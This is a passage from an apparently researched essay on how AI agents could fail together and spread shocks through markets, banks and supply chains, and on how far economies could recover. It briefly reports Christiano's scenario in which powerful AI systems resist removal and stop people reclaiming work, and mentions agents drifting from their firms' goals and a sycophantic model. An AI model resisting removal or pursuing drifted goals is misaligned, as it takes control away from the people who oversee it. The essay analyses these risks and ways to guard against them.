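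### Knight Capital in August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, it installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, the new code reused an old switch, which on the missed server turned on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function broke large orders into small ones. It no longer had a working count of the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

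Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Its staff couldn't find the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function began to run there too. The trading ended only when Knight shut the system off. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed other investors to rescue it within days.

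This was an ordinary software fault, with no learning system involved and no change in the market that could have caused the error. It still bears on two of the six premises. People took over quickly and made things worse, because they had to act before they understood the fault. But although this was one of the fastest automated failures on record, it caused few others, if any. The traders on the other side of Knight's orders made money, and Knight's rescuers kept it able to pay what it owed.

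### Experiments with AI investors

None of these events can reveal how AI agents would behave in a crisis. For that, researchers have begun to build artificial markets.

The largest official effort is still at an early stage and had no results to report in June 2026. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. BIS is building it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to learn what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. BIS also lists tests of what happens under stress and of ways to change the behaviour. In April 2026, the Bank of England told lawmakers that it was running scenarios and simulations on AI. It was responding to a parliamentary committee's charge that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach,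 according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a smaller experiment. It summarises a working paper, *Ex Machina*, and the European Central Bank published both. The researchers gave AI investors shares in a fund and asked each whether to stay or take its money out. If the fund's investments are bad enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do. If they are good enough, it survives even if everyone leaves. In between, it survives only if enough investors stay, so the right choice depends on what the others will do.

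One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They all withdrew their money, even when the fund was strong enough to survive anything. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

An example with invented numbers shows how the effect works. Suppose leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.6. After each round in which it stays, the investor moves its estimate of the value of staying 30% of the way towards what it has just received. The estimate can never be above 2, so two failures in a row bring it down to at most 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98. This is less than leaving pays, so the investor leaves. It then no longer finds out what staying would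 have paid, so nothing corrects the estimate. Two failures in a row occur after 30 rounds on average. Real Q-learning programs occasionally try the other action during training, which slows this process but did not prevent it in the experiment.

The second group, made up of language models, never left a strong fund. In the middle range the models disagreed, although they were copies with the same instructions, because the instructions didn't favour any particular belief about the other investors. When Anand and colleagues gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' beliefs became more alike and they tended to make the same choice. The Q-learning investors ignored such information.

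This complicates the worry about shared models. Identical copies did not all leave the fund together, and giving them different information made them act alike. Acting alike also doesn't guarantee safety, since the fund does well if everyone stays and fails if everyone leaves. However, the game is far simpler than a real market, and the Q-learning investors had learned only from the game.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by Federal Reserve staff (Hansen and Lee, 2025), also found that language models were less prone to follow the crowd than people are. The models played a trading game that finance professionals had played in an earlier study. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what others had done. The models relied more on their own hints than the professionals had, but they could still be led to herd when instructions to maximise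 profit made following the crowd the best choice. In a speech titled *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2025) said that generative AI in trading could either increase or decrease stability.

### A model of AI-managed household savings

Herding can also come from the rules around a model rather than from its assessments of companies. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage part of households' savings. Each agent assesses 20 large US companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The background price movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022.

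Half of the agents follow a volatility target, so they hold fewer shares when prices swing more. If the target is 12% a year and measured volatility rises from 12% to 16%, an agent cuts its holdings to 12/16, or 75%, of their former size. If AI agents manage 5% of the market, those with a volatility target need to sell 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.6%, of all shares. Kohli assumes that a year's trading equals the value of the whole market, so a normal day's trading is about 0.4% of it. The agents therefore all respond to the same volatility measurement by trying to sell about a day and a half's worth of normal trading. Three in ten agents also follow a rule that halves their holdings once the client has lost 15%.

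Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days. In the worst 1% of periods, the fall exceeded 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The fall grows more slowly than the agents' share because Kohli assumes a square-root law, under which four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far. If prices instead moved in proportion to sales, an initial fall would be multiplied by 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the further fall that each unit of falling prices causes. This is the same branching formula as before, and κ would reach 1 if the agents' share were large enough. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar threshold in a model of agents whose failures trigger further failures.

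Speed and timing made a large difference. Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. In the worst periods, the AI agents' effect was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older adviser's.

The replays of real crises gave mixed results. With agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash became 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, the crash was about 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and bought again as volatility fell. Fast crashes therefore seem to be the main danger.

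Most surprisingly, neither using more providers nor adding random noise to the agents' opinions measurably reduced the worst falls. The agents' opinions were equivalent to those of only about two independent investors, since one provider supplied 80% of them and different providers' models also tended to agree. But replacing that provider with ten equal ones changed the worst falls by 0.2%, well within the margin of error. Opinions mostly led agents to sell one company's shares and buy another's, whereas the risk rules made them sell everything at once. Random noise at the highest level made the worst falls 12% larger and reduced clients' welfare by about 2.3% a year on Kohli's measure, mainly through needless trading.

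Changes to the rules worked much better:

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Give agents different risk limits and measures | 52% smaller |
| Limit the agents' total trading on days of heavy flow | 27% to 59% smaller, depending on the limit |
| All three, with a middling limit | 63% smaller |
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
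| Random noise in opinions | No measurable change, or larger |

The best choice depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the limits reduced the worst falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34%, while varying the limits had no clear effect.

Having more providers did help when one of them failed. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten providers of equal size. This partly reconciles Kohli's findings with the argument by Nagaraj and Lee that nobody can diversify away the risk from a shared model. Relying less on one model limits the damage from a fault in it, but does little when every agent's rules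 require it to sell.

The ranking of the remedies is more trustworthy than the estimated sizes of their effects. Combining all three cut the worst falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. But this is the work of one independent researcher, and the simulation leaves out investors who would look for bargains during a forced sale and those who would sell ahead of it. The simulated agents also follow fixed rules rather than running on language models, so the simulation tests the effect of fast, similar rules but can't show whether a real agent would drop its rule, or apply it absurdly, in a crisis unlike any before.

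### Bank runs in minutes

Another danger is that AI agents could speed up bank runs, as Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) gives his reasoning. Until now, a customer has had to order every transfer. An AI agent could move its owner's money as soon as it noticed that another bank paid more interest or that the owner's bank looked shaky. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

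Speed matters because a bank that has to sell loans in a hurry gets less for them. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $15 million in cash and $93 million in sound loans, which would fetch only 80% of their value in a hurried sale. If depositors withdraw $40 million, the bank pays out its cash and sells $31.25 million of loans to raise the other $25 million. It still has $61.75 million in loans and owes $60 million, so it survives. If they withdraw $50 million, it has to sell $43.75 million of loans. That leaves it with $49.25 million in loans, less than the $50 million it still owes, so it fails. In this example, the bank fails if withdrawals exceed $47 million.

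A sound bank can fail if enough depositors withdraw their money, so each depositor has reason to withdraw if enough others seem likely to. This situation corresponds to the middle range in the experiment by Anand and colleagues, who say their framework extends to bank runs.

The bank can survive a $47 million run only if it has time to sell loans. If selling them takes two days and the withdrawals take ten minutes, it can pay only the $15 million it has in cash. Faster withdrawals have cut the run it can survive by two thirds, even though depositors are no more frightened and the loans are just as good. A central bank could lend the bank money against its loans, but someone would first have to value them and approve the lending.

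Bank runs can already happen quickly when customers have phones. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion in one day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. AI agents would make runs even faster, and might also draw in customers who would otherwise never have heard the rumours behind them.

Deposit insurance should stop much of the panic, and a capable agent would know which deposits the insurance covers. But Barr's mechanism also works through interest rates. If thousands of agents move insured money in the same minute to earn an extra quarter of a percent, the bank loses the cash even without any panic. The kind of agent would probably matter too, as it did in the experiment with fund investors.

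### How much of this is happening now

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI trading agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis, particularly if their objectives drift from the ones their firms gave them. She argued that it is no longer enough for supervisors to check that each firm uses its models well, and that someone must also observe and contain what the models do together.

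Barr made a similar point about traders with similar models, and TNOnline's *Fed* (2026) reports his warning that heavily indebted hedge funds could set off cascading sales. He raised that risk in connection with a fall in the value of AI investments, so it doesn't require AI traders, and the same mechanism operated in August 2007.

Both officials described something that has mostly not happened yet. Breeden cited evidence from an industry standards body that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. Barr said that, as far as he knew, nobody was using generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale.

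Other figures about AI in finance are easy to mistake for measures of trading by AI agents. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. Most such programs do one narrow job at high speed, whereas a language-model agent devises a strategy and carries it out. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% of whom used AI tools for investment decisions. Only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios, and an investor who takes a chatbot's advice still has to place the order. CNA reports that 87% of the Federal Reserve's survey contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but the concerns it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits at AI companies.

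AI agents may change household accounts before they change trading floors. According to Infobae, Barr said that large banks already find agents trying to act in customers' accounts, and can't always confirm that the agent is genuine or that the customer agreed. He named no banks and gave no numbers. The bank run he describes requires only that agents have access to current accounts, and customers can give them that access without waiting for their bank to adopt the technology.

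### What carries over to slower sectors

Similar rules and a signal that the programs' own actions could change were enough to cause the events of 2007 and 2010, even without clever or faulty programs. The food trade has both, since agents that buy extra oil when its price rises push the price up further. Kohli's results suggest that sharing a reordering rule might matter more than running on the same model. If a bank cuts a wholesaler's credit after a loss, the wholesaler has to cancel orders, just as the indebted hedge fund had to sell shares.

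Another likely common feature is that the firms that normally absorb shocks withdraw when one arrives. Market makers did so in 2007, and trading systems stopped automatically in 2010. A supplier that refuses to quote a price during a shortage protects itself in the same way, but leaves its customers to compete for whatever other suppliers still have.

Slower trade gives people more time to catch mistakes. An agent that makes 500 decisions a day would make about 16 in the 45 minutes in which Knight made 4 million trades. A manager could review all 16 if she knew something was wrong. But no exchange publishes the price of every case of oil second by second, and if she sees only a weekly summary, the agent can make 3,500 decisions before she reads about the first.

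The remedies carry over less well than the mechanisms. The five-second pause worked in 2010 because the companies behind the shares were as valuable as they had been that morning, and buyers only needed a moment to notice. No one has the power to pause the whole trade in cooking oil, and a pause would not produce any oil for restaurants that open that evening. Exchanges could cancel 20,000 bad trades by changing records, but changing records can't undo a delivery of milk that has gone sour. A central bank can create money and lend it to a sound bank within hours. That could help a wholesaler's bank keep lending, but it would not relieve a shortage of sunflower oil.

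Financial losses are also partly transfers. Much of the money Knight lost went to other traders, whereas food that spoils in the wrong warehouse is lost to everyone. A failure of the same dollar size could therefore do more harm in the food trade, even if it spread more slowly.

A financial cascade can also harm slower sectors whose own agents work perfectly. Cook describes how one reached Michigan after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw from such funds. The funds stopped buying the short-term debt that car-finance companies relied on, so fewer people could borrow to buy a car. Michigan's unemployment rate passed 14% in 2009, while the national rate peaked at 10%. The state's carmakers were already struggling before Lehman failed, so the cascade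 explains only part of that gap. People made the decisions at every step as it spread from banking to factory work.

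## How exposed the economy is and whether it could recover

Many people in Michigan lost their jobs because of the financial crisis, but the state's economy eventually recovered. A widespread failure of AI agents could be much milder or, in Christiano's account, much worse. How severe it would be depends mostly on whether the last two of the six premises are true, that buffers won't hold and that recovery will be slow or impossible.

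### From an outage to a collapse

The mildest outcome is an outage of hours or days. Many agents stop or act badly at once, people fix them or switch them off, and business resumes with nearly all firms intact. This requires only that the failures share a common cause or spread in a short cascade, and that reserves are too small to cover the interruption. Ordinary software has already caused outages like this.

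For an economic loss to last, the disruption must also outlast the reserves of many firms whose customers can't easily go elsewhere, and some of the damage must remain after the agents work again. By then, the food wholesaler might be bankrupt and its purchasing staff might have taken other jobs.

Much more has to go wrong for people to be unable to recover from a collapse than for an outage to be expensive. The failure has to stop supplies of food, water or power in most places at once, so that no unaffected region can send enough help. It has to last longer than people can live on what they have stored. Repair also has to depend on the systems that have failed, or on knowledge that nobody has any more. Countries have rebuilt after wars that destroyed much of their industry, usually because many people still knew how to run it and outsiders helped. In Christiano's story, people can't start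 again because powerful AI systems resist removal. Without such systems, lost knowledge and broken supplies would have to prevent recovery on their own.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the official data. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

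An executive order then led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms unsure of the answer rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. An earlier change in wording had a larger effect. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that broadening the question raised the measured share of firms using AI from about 10% to 17% without a surge in use.

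Other surveys give very different figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with a survey in which 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

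Most of these figures include chatbots and voice recognition as well as agents. For agents, the best recent survey is Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues' *The state of AI in 2026*, which the consultancy McKinsey published in August. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up the use of agents in at least one function, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The use of agents also varied within organisations. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's figures as 12% of respondents for IT departments and 3% for manufacturing.

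The wholesaler's purchasing agent would still be unusual. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used a special supplement to the Census survey, found that businesses were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing. Wholesale trade was among the sectors that lagged in adopting AI. Two thirds of the businesses that used AI said it only helped with tasks that people still did. However, about 10% of the businesses approached responded, and those with no interest in AI may have been less likely to respond.

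### How many agents act without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, the individual actions that its customers' agents took through software. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake.

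Irreversible actions can affect a large share of jobs even if they are a small share of all actions. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job that took 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, in which case many jobs would contain none and a few would contain several.

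People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did so in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well for a programmer who watches the screen, but much less well for a manager who reads a weekly summary.

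All of this evidence comes from customers of one company, Anthropic, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions, and the company can't see whether a customer has someone check the work later. It says some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.

### Use is not dependence

A restaurant that uses AI to write its menus and one that lets an agent order all its food would each count as one business using AI. If the AI stopped working, the first restaurant would barely be affected, while the second might run out of food.

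Most current use seems closer to the menus. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of surveyed small firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

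The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has come closest to asking firms whether they depend on AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 78% of small-business users told the Chamber that limiting their access to AI would slow their growth. That does not mean they would have to close without it.

A better measure would be how long a firm could keep serving its customers without its agents. Suppose it has enough stock for *b* days of normal sales, and its staff can do a share *m* of the agents' work by hand. Each day without agents uses up 1 − *m* days' worth of stock, so the firm can last

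*T* = *b*/(1 − *m*) days

If the wholesaler has six days of stock and its staff can place 60% of the usual orders by hand, it can last *T* = 6/0.4 = 15 days. If they can place only 20%, it can last seven and a half. The firm will run out of stock if repairing or replacing the agents takes longer than *T*.

An average of *T* across the whole economy would be misleading. If half the wholesalers in a city could last thirty days and the rest could last one, the average would be about fifteen days, but half the city's supply would be gone on the second day. A more useful measure would be the share of each trade that could get through an outage of a day, a week or a month.

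Surveys could ask firms to estimate their own *T*, but few managers have had reason to find out what it is. A firm would learn much more by switching its agents off for a day. It would also learn whether its suppliers could take an order by telephone, since both the buyer and the supplier need a fallback. If 80% of buyers and 80% of suppliers can still do business by hand, and a buyer's ability to do so is unrelated to its supplier's, only 64% of trading pairs can.

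### Two failures of shared software

Two recent outages show that recovery depends on more than fixing the original fault. Both came from ordinary software rather than a learning system processing unfamiliar data, so they are evidence about dependence and repair, but not about how agents behave in new situations.

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that made the software try to read a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they belonged largely to organisations that took security seriously, including airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, which insures companies against such outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4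 billion directly. That is about 7% of the roughly $80 billion of goods and services the US economy produces in a day.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed couldn't download the correction because they crashed again each time they started. Someone usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. Many also needed a recovery key to unlock their disks, and some firms had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too. It took about ten days to bring nearly all the machines back.

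Firms with the same fault also recovered very differently. Most US airlines were running fairly normally within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million. Even after its computers were working again, its program for assigning crews couldn't catch up with the number of changes. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems.

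The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began late on 19 October 2025 in its data centres in northern Virginia. Two automated programs that maintained the same internet address list interfered with each other and left the entry for an important database empty. The programs couldn't repair the entry, so engineers had to do it by hand. The outage disrupted thousands of services, including Snapchat, the payment service Venmo and several British banks. Parametrix estimated the direct loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models such risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million.

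The database was back in less than three hours, but the whole outage lasted about fifteen. According to AWS, once the database recovered, a system that manages its servers tried to renew its connections to a great many of them at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and had to start again, so the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually got the system working again by limiting new work and restarting parts of it.

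Neither event came close to a collapse, and both ended quickly for most people. Airline staff wrote out boarding passes by hand and hospitals used paper records. Engineers at both companies understood their systems well enough to find the faults within hours. Faulty agents might be harder to diagnose, because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads code. A provider could still restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic model, but this would only help if the earlier version didn't have the same weakness.

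### How the fallback decays

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in factories and power stations that had automated most of their controls. People still had to watch the machinery and take over when something went wrong. But people lose skills they don't use, and nobody can pay full attention for long to a process that hardly ever fails. An operator who takes over also has to work out what state the process is in before doing anything useful. By then the automatic controls may have hidden the trouble by compensating for it until they no longer could.

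Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of automated plants had operators who had once run the process by hand, an advantage that later plants would not have. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Some evidence suggests that this can happen quickly with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced a program to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without the program in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648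 after.

A drop of six points is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study was observational, and other things changed during it. The total number of examinations, including those done with the program, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed. The study makes a loss of skill plausible, but it needs repeating. On the other hand, these doctors still did every examination themselves, so they got much more practice than a buyer who no longer places orders.

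Skills also disappear when people leave. Suppose 15% of the wholesaler's experienced buyers leave each year, and their replacements have only ever supervised the agent. After five years, 44% of the experienced buyers remain. The share of orders that staff can place by hand has fallen from 60% to about 27%, so the firm can last about eight days without its agent, down from 15. If it has also cut its stock from six days' worth to two because the agent is so reliable, it can last less than three days. The firm would have given the Census survey the same answer throughout those five years.

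Few firms seem to have lost many staff to AI yet. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of firms in the Census supplement said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and that the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In the McKinsey survey, which asked only organisations that use AI, 14% of respondents said AI had contributed to a decline in employment over the past year, but 39% expected a decline in the next. Expectations were too high in the previous year's survey, when 32% expected a decline, more than twice the share that later reported one. These figures are mildly reassuring, but employee counts don't show whether people who keep their jobs are losing skills.

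Records can decay too. An experienced buyer knows which supplier will open on a Sunday and which one exaggerates. If an agent has handled these relationships for years, that knowledge may exist only in its notes, which might be stored on the provider's servers and inaccessible during an outage. Similarly, if no employee has read the code an agent wrote, the organisation may need an agent to repair it. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents.

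### The point of no recovery

Christiano wrote in 2019 that society would eventually reach a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". He gave no way to calculate where that point lies, but a simple model shows how such a point could exist.

Let *x* be the share of firms that are working. Suppose that during a crisis each working firm has an 8% chance of breaking down on a given day. To resume work, a broken firm needs a part from one firm and a technician from another. If each is available with probability *x*, and half of the attempted repairs succeed, a broken firm's daily chance of repair is 0.5*x*². Repairs and breakdowns balance when

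0.5*x*² × (1 − *x*) = 0.08*x*

Dividing both sides by 0.5*x* gives

*x*(1 − *x*) = 0.16

This has two solutions, 20% and 80%. If a shock leaves more than 20% of firms working, the economy returns to 80%. If it leaves fewer, firms break down faster than the others can repair them, and eventually none are working. With 10% working, for example, repairs restore 0.45% of all firms in a day while 0.8% break down.

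Now suppose that people can also repair 1% of the broken firms each day using only the tools and knowledge they have kept, without help from any other firm. With 10% of firms working, this restores another 0.9% of all firms a day, which is enough to turn the decline into a recovery. The threshold disappears, and the economy recovers even if every firm has stopped. A rate of 0.4% a day would be just enough. A small fallback can therefore keep a terrible crisis from becoming permanent, and people would have to lose nearly all of their ability to make these repairs before the economy reached Christiano's point.

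Recovery could still come too late for many people. At a recovery rate of 1% a day, an economy that had stopped completely would need about seven weeks to get half its firms working, and few cities have enough food to last that long. The model also treats all firms alike. Losing the power companies would do far more damage than losing the same number of restaurants, and restoring power first would speed up the rest of the recovery.

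### Whether slow adoption prevents this

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them, which took around 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption will be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change their procedures, earn trust and satisfy regulators. Failures along the way would be limited, and people would learn from them. Since nobody can foresee every failure, they want governments to prioritise resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

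The survey evidence mostly fits this view so far. Businesses use AI least in producing, sourcing and distributing goods, and most use it to help people rather than replace them. But adoption has been slightly faster than businesses expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it.

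Being cautious about using agents in critical work may also protect the economy less than it appears to. CrowdStrike's software played no part in treating hospital patients, but its failure still delayed surgeries. Agents are most common in software engineering, and every other sector runs on software. A power company could keep agents out of its control room and still use programs that agents wrote.

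Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee that the fallback survives. Over thirty years, a whole generation of experienced staff can retire, and their skills can be lost without anyone having decided to give them up. Electricity spread slowly too, and hardly any city could now go a month without it. But the example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since people have lived with this dependence for a century. Engineers know how to restart a dead grid, and hospitals keep generators.

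Christiano expected a much faster change. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he guessed that it would take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave two reasons why it would be hard to take work back from AI. There might be no comparably efficient alternative, so opting out would require many people to coordinate. And by the time people were sure that things were going badly, the AI systems might be powerful enough to stop them. His first reason also applies to agents that want nothing. If the wholesaler goes back to human buyers while its competitors keep their agents, it may lose its customers before those agents fail.

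The two views make different predictions that people could check in the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor would look right if firms that had relied on agents for five years could still do most of the work by hand, and if firms reduced their agents' authority after serious mistakes. Their case would also be stronger if the share of irreversible actions stayed low as agents moved from programming into purchasing, lending and medicine.

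Christiano's warning would look stronger if, in several essential trades at once, firms could no longer last without agents for as long as repairs usually take. It would also be a bad sign if firms kept running an agent they knew to be faulty because nobody was left to do its job. It would be worse still if repair crews could no longer work without the same agents, because the small independent capacity that removes the threshold in the model would be disappearing. If successive outages of similar length each did more damage than the last, even after allowing for the growth in AI use, dependence would probably be growing faster than the adoption figures show.

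## Measures against failures and their spread

A firm cannot prevent droughts or supplier bankruptcies, so it can do little about the first premise, that agents will meet untested situations, except give its agents less to do. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial regulators from the major economies, suggested such limits in draft guidance on AI in June 2026. For example, a company's directors might rule out fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. The draft also describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for trading. The bank postponed using the model, and gave up whatever it would have earned, because the training data did not represent the data the model would meet in use and the model did not consistently beat the older one.

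### Detecting unfamiliar situations

The second premise, that training does not determine how an agent behaves in new situations, matters less if the agent can recognise such a situation and stop. A detector scores each case by how different it looks from the training data. When the score passes a threshold, the agent declines to act or asks a person. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar cases but also sends more ordinary ones to a person.

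Suppose the purchasing agent makes 500 decisions a day. On an ordinary day 5 of them are unfamiliar, and during a drought 200 are. With a high threshold, the detector flags 80% of unfamiliar decisions and 2% of familiar ones. With a low threshold, it flags 95% of unfamiliar decisions and 10% of familiar ones. Each flag takes the manager five minutes to check.

| Day and threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Checking time |
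|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, high threshold | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Ordinary day, low threshold | 4.75 | 0.25 | 50 | 4.5 hours |
| Drought, high threshold | 160 | 40 | 6 | 14 hours |

Lowering the threshold catches three more unfamiliar cases every four days, with about 53 extra false alarms per extra case caught. If checking an alarm takes five minutes of the manager's time, at a cost of $5, each extra catch costs about $270. That is worth paying if a missed case does more than $270 of damage on average. During the drought nearly every alarm is justified, but the manager can't check them all, much as Waymo's operators could not answer all the cars.

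Detectors also miss some changes that matter. In 2024 Trinh and colleagues tested several on CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the coin. Sophisticated methods were poor at recognising that the agent was in trouble. A simple rule that made the agent ask for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it did better. The detectors may have missed the change because a coin looks the same in an unusual place. A similar rule could make the purchasing agent call the manager when a routine purchase takes too long. It would not catch the agent that buys oil close to its use-by date, because those deals close quickly.

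Recent tests on language-model agents are more encouraging. Bonagiri and colleagues found in 2025 that such agents tend to continue despite signs of danger. When the researchers told the agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Adding the instruction takes almost no effort, but the agent still has to recognize the danger, and an agent with a wrong goal may not.

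A developer could instead use the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh reported in 2025 that training a language model to be a chatbot makes these probabilities match its actual success rate less closely. On multiple-choice questions, though, wrong answers still tended to have lower probabilities, so a threshold could catch some errors. A threshold might work less well on open-ended tasks, where Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence had become no better at separating success from failure.

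Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help can come to perform as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. This guarantee concerns the long run, and it offers little reassurance in a week when most decisions are new and the mentor has never seen such a market either.

Declining to act has its own risks. An agent that stops buying oil during a shortage leaves the wholesaler's shelves empty. The agent therefore needs a safe default, such as repeating last month's order if the price is below a fixed limit, until the manager answers.

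### Releasing updates in stages

A provider can reduce the chance that many agents fail together by giving each update to a few customers first. Suppose 10,000 firms rent the same purchasing agent, each agent makes 500 decisions a day, and an update makes one decision in 1,000 go wrong. If every firm gets the update at once, the agents make 5,000 bad decisions on the first day, compared with 50 if only 1% of firms get it. Fifty bad decisions may be enough for the provider to notice the fault and withdraw the update before it reaches the other firms.

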